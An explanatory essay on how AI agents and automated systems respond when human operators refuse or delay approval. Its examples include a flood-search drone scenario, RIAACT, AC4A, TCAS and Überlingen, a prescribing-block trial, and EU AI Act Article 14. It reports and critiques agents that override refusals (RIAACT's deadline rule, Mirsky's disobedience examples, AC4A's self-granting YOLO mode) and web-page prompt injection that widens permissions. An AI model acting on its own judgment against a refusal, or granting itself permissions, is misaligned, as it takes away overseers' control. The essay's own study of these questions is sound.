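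For the flood search, this suggests that whoever reassigns Drone 2 should see what the other drones and crews are doing and be able to protect work already under way. But an operator who is busy with a helicopter may not have time to do this.

### Working while an approval is pending

Software agents often stop all their work when one action needs approval. With the toolkit described in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, a person can answer some of the pending requests and let those actions continue, but the run pauses again for the rest.

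*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a design that lets the agent do other work in the meantime. Pan and Hou built it for a business system that manages maintenance requests, staff training and similar tasks across shops and brands.

1. The agent proposes an action that needs approval. The system saves the action's exact details and its risk assessment, and sends them to an approver.
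2. The agent receives an identification number for the pending request. It can then take up other tasks, tell the user about the delay or plan an alternative.
3. When the approver decides, the system notifies the agent. After an approval, the saved action goes ahead with its original details. After a refusal, the agent receives the approver's reason and can pass it on to the user.

If the operator's reason for refusing is "Wrong branch", the agent can propose the right one, but if the reason is "We're closing that branch", the agent should drop the task.

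In a test of 50 tasks, an agent completed 44 with the new tools and 32 with conventional ones. But Pan and Hou didn't test the approval feature separately, and the tools differed in several other ways, including how they searched for information and reported errors. The approval feature may not have contributed to the gain.

The agent must choose its other work carefully. While it waits for permission to publish new prices at every branch, it can deal with a broken door at one of them. It can also draft an email about the new prices, but shouldn't send it, because the approver may still refuse the change.

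Other work done while an action is pending can also make that action unsafe. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated bank in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. A transfer was approved on condition that a minimum balance remained, but another authorised payment reduced the balance before the agent resumed. The transfer still went ahead, breaking the condition, in all four such runs with each of three language models. An agent therefore needs to check again before it acts, even if the action's exact details were saved.

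### Keeping track of what remains

After a refusal, the agent needs to identify which other tasks depended on the refused step. For example, if the operator refuses to let Drone 2 photograph Sector B, the ambulance team can't use its pictures to choose a road, but Drone 3 can still search Sector C. Stopping every task would leave Drone 3 idle unnecessarily, while stopping only the refused flight would leave the ambulance team waiting for pictures that won't arrive.

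Language models can separate refused work from permitted work when the instructions are clear. Deng and colleagues tested three models on 72 refusals in simulated shop tasks, under pressures such as an urgent delivery. The models avoided the refused action and completed the permitted work that went with it every time.

The software around the models was less reliable. CrewAI, a widely used toolkit, failed to carry out 336 of the 672 approved actions in the main test. After a pause, it still had the approval on record but didn't put the work back on its schedule. When the researchers repaired the scheduling, all 672 actions went ahead. They had deliberately chosen situations likely to expose such faults, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

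A new instruction may also fail to cancel an old one. In another banking test, a new message withdrew the agent's approval for one transfer and approved a different one. In all four runs with each model, the software made the old transfer before it processed the message. An operator who sends Drone 2 to Sector D should therefore be able to cancel any earlier approval for Sector B without relying on the agent to read the new order first.

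A goal can also get lost during a handover. The agent may record that a boat crew has taken over Sector B when the crew never saw the message. It should keep the sector on its list, marked as needing an owner, until a person or agent accepts it. If nobody does, the agent should tell the operator that the sector remains unsearched. The operator can then find someone else or decide to abandon the search, and either is better than everyone assuming that somebody else is searching the sector.

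Acceptance doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. Deng and colleagues also had agents pass approved banking work to a specialist agent, along with a record of what the user had refused. They ran 16 tests per model, including some controls without a handover. Approved work went missing in none of the tests with GPT-6.1-Sol, one with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and seven with Claude Haiku 5.5. The procedures differed between models, so the figures aren't a fair ranking, but they are a good reason to check the result after a handover.

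Whoever takes over the task also has to know about the refusal. A boat crew that knows only that Sector B needs searching might launch its own small drone into the helicopter's path.

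## Choosing a response before a deadline, and who has the final say

The operator and the agent could probably settle many of their disagreements if they had enough time to compare what they know. But in a flood they may have only a few minutes, and a discussion that overruns can leave them with no plan. The agent's designers have to decide when the agent should stop discussing and who has the final say if the two still disagree.

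### Planning for disagreement with RIAACT

*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) describes a planner that works out how long a human and a team of agents should spend on a disagreement. The planner builds on the transfer-of-control strategies of Scerri and colleagues, which set who decides and for how long. Earlier planners of this kind assumed the human's decision was always right. But in disaster simulations, teams sometimes did worse when they followed a human commander, who could see the whole emergency but not what each fire engine was dealing with.

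The planner describes each team decision as a set of states.

| State | Possible next steps |
| --- | --- |
| Agents in charge, no decision yet | Decide, or hand the decision to the human |
| Human in charge, no decision yet | Decide, or hand the decision to the agents |
| Agents have decided, human agrees | Carry it out |
| Agents have decided, human disagrees | Carry it out anyway, or try to resolve the disagreement |
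| Human has decided, agents don't object | Carry it out |
| Human has decided, agents object | Carry it out anyway, or try to resolve the disagreement |
| Finished | None |

The agents object only if they expect the human's decision to substantially harm the team. If they don't know enough to judge, they accept the decision.

Each step takes an uncertain amount of time. The planner therefore uses a time-dependent Markov decision process, in which the best action depends on the state and on the time left before the deadline. If t is the time left, the value of being in state s is:

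V(s, t) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × ∫ d(τ) × [R + V(s′, t − τ)] dτ

P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a leads to state s′, d(τ) describes how likely the action is to take time τ, and R is the reward. The integral runs from 0 to t, so an action that overruns the deadline brings no reward. The planner treats time as continuous because with long time steps it could miss the right moment to act, and very short ones would create too many states to compute.

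In a test problem with ten buildings at risk, the agents' decision was worth 6 if the human agreed with it and 5 if not. A human decision was worth 7.5 with agreement and 6 without. (The paper prints those last two figures the other way round, but resolving an objection to a human decision would then never pay.) Humans needed about 3 seconds to decide and agents about half a second. Resolving a disagreement took 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The planner produced these rules:

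| State | With more time left | With less time left | Switch at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human in charge | Let the human decide | Hand over to the agents | 3.6 s |
| Agents in charge | Hand over to the human | Let the agents decide | 3.9 s |
| Agents have decided, human disagrees | Try to resolve it | Carry out the agents' decision | 14.8 s |

The last threshold is much longer than the average discussion because the team has more to lose than to gain. Agreement would raise the reward from 5 to 6, but running out of time would reduce it to 0. A discussion is therefore worth starting only if it has at least a 5/6 (about 83%) chance of finishing in time. With these durations, the team needs nearly 14 seconds to have that chance, plus a moment to carry out the decision.

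Schurr and colleagues also tested the planner in DEFACTO, a disaster simulation with six fire engines and a simulated human commander. The agents objected to a decision the commander had made, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires would spread out of control. Following the planner's rules saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the commander's decision, on average over 50 runs for each of five discussion lengths.

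| Average discussion (standard deviation) | Approximate chance of finishing within 8.7 s |
| --- | --- |
| 3 s (1 s) | Almost 100% |
| 6 s (4 s) | 75% |
| 9 s (5 s) | 48% |
| 12 s (6 s) | 29% |
| 12 s (2 s) | 5% |

The advantage shrank as discussions grew longer, but it was statistically significant even in the last case. This is surprising because, under the test problem's figures, only the three-second discussion would be worth starting, and the planner should have accepted the commander's decision at once in the other cases. The simulation may have used different rewards or penalized a late agreement less severely. No real commander took part, so the results don't show how long people would need to settle such an argument.

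When several agents work together, the planner has them commit jointly to resolving a disagreement. This keeps an operator with five drones, for example, from having the same argument with each one.

### Breaking off a discussion

In the 2008 model, an action runs until it finishes. A 2009 version added actions that the team can interrupt at any moment, which makes starting a discussion less risky.

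Suppose darkness will end all flying in ten minutes. The operator has refused the flight to Sector B but has already approved a fallback search of Sector C, which is worth 3. If the operator and the agent agree on a plan for Sector B, it will be worth 8 on average. Their discussion will take either less than three minutes or more than ten.

| Chance that it takes less than three minutes | Search Sector C at once | Discuss without a limit | Discuss, but break off after three minutes |
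| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 3 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 35% | 3 | 2.8 | 4.75 |

With a 35% chance of a quick agreement, a discussion without a limit is worth slightly less than giving up on Sector B immediately. Setting a limit makes the discussion clearly worth trying, because Sector C is still available if the discussion fails.

With less than 14.8 seconds left, RIAACT's agents carry out their own decision even though the human disagrees, but this does not settle who should have the final say. Under management by consent, the drone agent can't act over the operator's objection. It can use the same calculation to decide when to stop talking, but it must then fall back on an action the operator has approved, such as searching Sector C.

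### Fixing the response in advance

RIAACT needs estimates of how long a discussion will take and how much it will help, but designers often have neither. They can instead choose the agent's response before it starts work.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) takes this approach with language-model agents that use websites and other software. The system blocks any access to protected data or functions that the user's permissions don't cover. For example, a user might let the agent read the calendar for July 2026 but not change it. The agent's standing instructions set one of four modes, which determines what happens after a block.

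| Mode | What happens after a block | Equivalent in the flood search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | The agent asks the user for permission and specifies what the system blocked | The agent asks for access to Sector B |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way around the blocked resource, or asks how to proceed | The agent suggests Sector C |
| Infer | A language model drafts the missing permission, and the user has to confirm it | The operator receives a draft permission for Drone 2 to enter Sector B |
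| YOLO | A language model drafts and grants the permission, and the agent tries again until it succeeds | Drone 2 flies |

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure modes, as long as users create the permissions themselves. In the other two modes, an attacker could manipulate the language model into drafting too broad a permission, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. They say YOLO gives no security beyond a log of what happened, and recommend it only for experiments or where checking the log afterwards is enough.

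An operator who refuses has considered the action and decided against it, whereas a user who hasn't granted a permission may just never have thought of it. After a refusal, Infer would send the operator the same request again, and YOLO would overrule the refusal.

A fixed mode is predictable and requires no probabilities, but it doesn't account for the deadline. The Ask mode works well when the operator has ten minutes, but badly when a drone has 30 seconds of charge left. Designers can avoid this problem by setting a time limit after which the agent switches modes. The drone agent could spend three minutes asking about Sector B, then move on to the approved search of Sector C.

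### How TCAS responds to a crew that doesn't comply

When two aircraft are about to collide, there is no time for discussion. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) estimates the distance, closing speed and altitude of nearby aircraft from their radio signals. If one comes too close, TCAS first alerts the crew to look for it. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the version that airliners carry, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

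The operators here are the pilots, who refuse an advisory by not following it. They rarely have time to explain, so TCAS has to detect their response from the aircraft's movement.

It would be dangerous to keep repeating "climb" to a crew that is descending, because the other aircraft may be descending as instructed. TCAS can instead reverse its advice. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and 30 seconds from meeting. If one climbs and the other descends, each at 1,500 feet per minute, they pass 1,500 feet apart. If both descend at that rate, they collide. If TCAS notices the problem after 15 seconds and sends the complying aircraft up, they pass about 750 feet apart. (The real gap would be smaller because an aircraft takes a few seconds to change direction.)

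### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller didn't know about these advisories and repeated the instruction to the Tupolev. Its crew followed the controller's instruction, the Boeing's crew followed the TCAS advisory, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

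The Tupolev's crew had contradictory instructions from a person and a machine, and the rules at the time didn't make clear enough which to follow. TCAS also failed to reverse its advice. According to *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, the version then in use (7.0) would not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, as two aircraft descending together easily can. EUROCONTROL lists this flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident in which two airliners narrowly missed each other near Yaizu, Japan.

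International procedures now specify in advance that pilots must follow the advisory even if a controller has told them to do something else. A controller who learns of an advisory must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, states that pilots must comply immediately. There are limited exceptions. In the United States, for example, pilots may decline an advisory if they believe it would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of keeping a safe distance.

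Version 7.1 fixed the flaw in the reversals. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the updated software monitors whether each crew is complying, according to NBAA (2012), the US business aviation association. If one crew isn't, TCAS reverses its advice to the crew that is and changes the other crew's advisory to fit what they are already doing. It can also reverse its advice if the other aircraft has no TCAS and moves in the same vertical direction as the aircraft that does.

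The new version also replaced a confusing instruction, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", with "Level off, level off". Pilots who heard the old instruction often increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it, so some apparent refusals had been misunderstandings.

An EU regulation published in December 2011 gave operators in European airspace until 1 December 2015 to upgrade existing aircraft to Version 7.1, according to EUROCONTROL's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012). Version 7.1 and a newer system, ACAS Xa/Xo, are now the only collision-avoidance systems Europe mandates, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

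TCAS's instructions take priority over the controller's, but the pilots still control the aircraft. When they don't comply, TCAS bases its next advice on what they are actually doing, so that it can still keep everyone safe. The drone agent could do the same if a boat crew ignored its request to leave Sector B. It should plan its drones' routes around the boat instead of repeating the request.

### How often pilots follow the advice

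In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours to study how pilots respond to TCAS. Pilots followed only 38% of resolution advisories. In 58% of cases, they didn't follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the share who flew in the opposite direction at 34%.

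Measured compliance depends on when and how researchers judge a response. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses two scoring methods and several time limits. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, although pilots still weren't flying almost a third of the advisories correctly. Airbus cites a EUROCONTROL estimate that pilots don't correctly follow more than 40% of advisories. An agent that judges too soon could mistake a slow response for a refusal and reverse advice that the crew was about to follow.

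The radar data don't show why pilots failed to comply, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, notes that the researchers didn't examine the reasons. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and decided that the advisory was unnecessary. The summary also reports that an average of 50 aircraft a day flew in a mode that warns of nearby traffic but gives no resolution advisories, so their pilots had none to refuse.

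It's also unclear how much danger resulted. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL found cases in which an incorrect response left aircraft much closer together, but too few to draw statistically significant conclusions. Airlines may provide more detailed evidence, since their trade association, IATA, planned to add compliance measures to its shared safety dashboard in 2025.

### A prescribing block that was too effective

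Hospital software can go further and stop a person from acting. A team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding.

Between August 2006 and February 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres in Philadelphia to usual practice or to an almost unavoidable block. To get past the block, clinicians usually had to phone the pharmacy. The software was in effect proposing that they leave out one of the drugs, and they could refuse by ordering it anyway.

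| | Block | Usual practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The block was about four times as effective as usual practice. But Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had received necessary treatment late. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, though none came to harm.

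Those four cases amount to about 2% of the alerts in the group with the block. The figures don't measure how many dangerous reactions the block prevented, so we can't tell from them whether it did more good than harm. The study's measure of success was also flawed, because it could count a clinician's decision to give up on one drug as the desired response even when the patient needed both.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommended using such blocks very sparingly, where there is no acceptable alternative. The example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The combination of warfarin and the antibiotic is different because some patients need both.

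In later research, there is more evidence on alerts in general than on blocks. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found better prescribing. Randomised trials found an improvement less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit. Most of the studies didn't meet the review's quality criteria.

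Bell and colleagues sorted alerts by whether they interrupted clinicians, not by whether clinicians could overrule them, so the review doesn't show whether blocks are worth their risks. All four studies of alerts that required no response also reported better prescribing, which suggests software can sometimes change behaviour without making refusal difficult.

### The case for letting every refusal stand

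The simplest rule is that an agent never takes an action the operator has refused. The operator then knows what a refusal will do, and nobody has to work out afterwards whether the agent had a good enough reason to ignore it.

The rule also protects people when the agent doesn't know something important, such as that a helicopter is missing from its map. Software should enforce the rule, because the agent's incentive to defer in the Off-Switch Game is fragile.

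Even an accurate agent would often be wrong to intervene if real emergencies were rare. Suppose one refusal in 1,000 would lead to disaster, and the agent classifies 99% of refusals correctly. Over 1,000 refusals, it would overrule the operator about 11 times, and about 10 of those would be mistakes.

The main objection is that a mistaken refusal can also kill people. If the operator refuses to let a drone leave a landing site because they haven't noticed the water rising, the agent may lose the only drone that could find survivors. Such an oversight is realistic, since most operators in Tessier and Dehais's battery experiment missed the warnings on their screens.

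A strict rule can also leave the agent with no safe option. If the operator won't let a flying drone land where it is or fly home, the drone will eventually fall. The operator probably doesn't want that, but may not have considered the combined effect of the two refusals.

### The case for narrow exceptions

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that agents should sometimes depart from instructions to protect the people they work with. The standard example is a guide dog that refuses its handler's command to cross a road when a car is coming.

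Mirsky describes five steps, based on earlier work with Peter Stone. The agent keeps long-term goals such as the handler's safety, interprets the immediate instruction, and infers how the handler plans to carry it out. It then checks whether that plan conflicts with any of the goals. If it does, the agent can propose another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the instruction. A robot guide might see that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage, and suggest another route before they reach it.

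The guide dog example supports refusing to act more strongly than it supports acting against a refusal. By staying on the pavement, the dog prevents a dangerous action without taking one itself. In the flood search, the equivalent would be an agent declining to launch Drone 2 because it could see another aircraft nearby. The comparison wouldn't justify launching the drone after the operator had refused.

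Some of Mirsky's other examples involve acting against a refusal. In one, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. But the user may have chosen that wording for a legal reason that the software has no information about. The example also conflicts with Mirsky's own description of such support tools, which leaves the user to decide whether to accept a correction. A warehouse robot's entry into a restricted zone during an emergency is easier to justify, though the robot might not have information about why people restricted the zone.

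Mirsky acknowledges several risks. It may be unclear who is responsible when an agent overrides someone and causes harm. People may trust the agent less even when it was right. Attackers could also get around an agent's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey. Mirsky therefore recommends starting with settings in which the agent and its human teammates fully share goals, defining clearly where the agent may act on its own, and leaving ultimate control with human designers.

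The two positions are closer if people agree on an exception in advance. Suppose the operator approves this rule before takeoff: "If a drone has only enough charge to get home with its reserve intact, it returns by the cleared route, whatever else I have told it." If the operator later refuses the return flight because they are concentrating on the video, the drone goes home anyway, because the operator approved the rule when they had time to think.

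That exception is defensible because it depends on a battery reading rather than the agent's opinion of the operator, and because it takes the drone to a place people have already judged safe. A rule that let the agent ignore the operator whenever it was sure they were wrong would have neither advantage. The exception can still fail, since the helicopter may have moved onto the cleared route, so the agent should announce the return before it starts and let the operator choose another safe landing site.

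An exception that managers agreed months earlier is harder to justify if the operator on duty doesn't know about it. The operator may refuse the return flight, assume the drone will stay where it is, and direct the helicopter into its path. TCAS avoids much of this problem because pilots and controllers learn in training that its instructions take priority over a controller's.

### What EU law requires

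Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, so it might well cover the agent in the flood search. The requirement for a safe state would matter there, because an emergency stop that cut a flying drone's motors could injure someone below.

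Article 14 doesn't specify what an agent should do after a refusal, and it doesn't explicitly rule out exceptions that people have approved beforehand. But it would be hard to reconcile the article with an agent carrying out a refused flight because it trusted its own judgement more. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, the article also requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control.

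Amendments in 2026 postponed these requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for the high-risk uses on the Act's own list, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws.

### What to do when nobody answers

Designers also have to choose what the agent does if the operator doesn't answer before the deadline. Silence can be a sign of danger, which is a reason not to let the agent act just because its own calculation favours the action.

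In the flood search, the agent initially puts the chance of danger in Sector B at 0.3, which makes the flight worth +1. The danger is an approaching helicopter, and the operator may be too busy talking to its pilot by radio to refuse the flight. Suppose the operator fails to answer 60% of the time when a helicopter is coming and 20% of the time otherwise. If nobody answers, the chance of danger rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56, and the flight is then worth about −6.9.

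The best default depends partly on what is already happening.

| Situation | Default if nobody answers |
| --- | --- |
| Drone 2 is on safe ground and needs approval to take off | It stays there, and the agent contacts another authorised person |
| Drone 3 is searching an approved area and asks to continue into the next one | It finishes the approved area and returns |
| Drone 4 is hovering and needs a new destination | It returns by the approved route before it uses its reserve charge |

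In each case, the drone does only what the operator has already approved.

Sometimes the default has to end something already under way. *"Antibiotic hardstop" on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) describes an Australian hospital system that ends antibiotic orders after five days unless the prescriber sets a different length. The aim is to make doctors review the treatment and to reduce unnecessary use. But if a patient needs a sixth day and nobody notices that the order has ended, the default could delay necessary treatment, as the prescribing block did in Philadelphia. A warning on day four, sent to a second doctor if the first doesn't respond, would reduce that risk.
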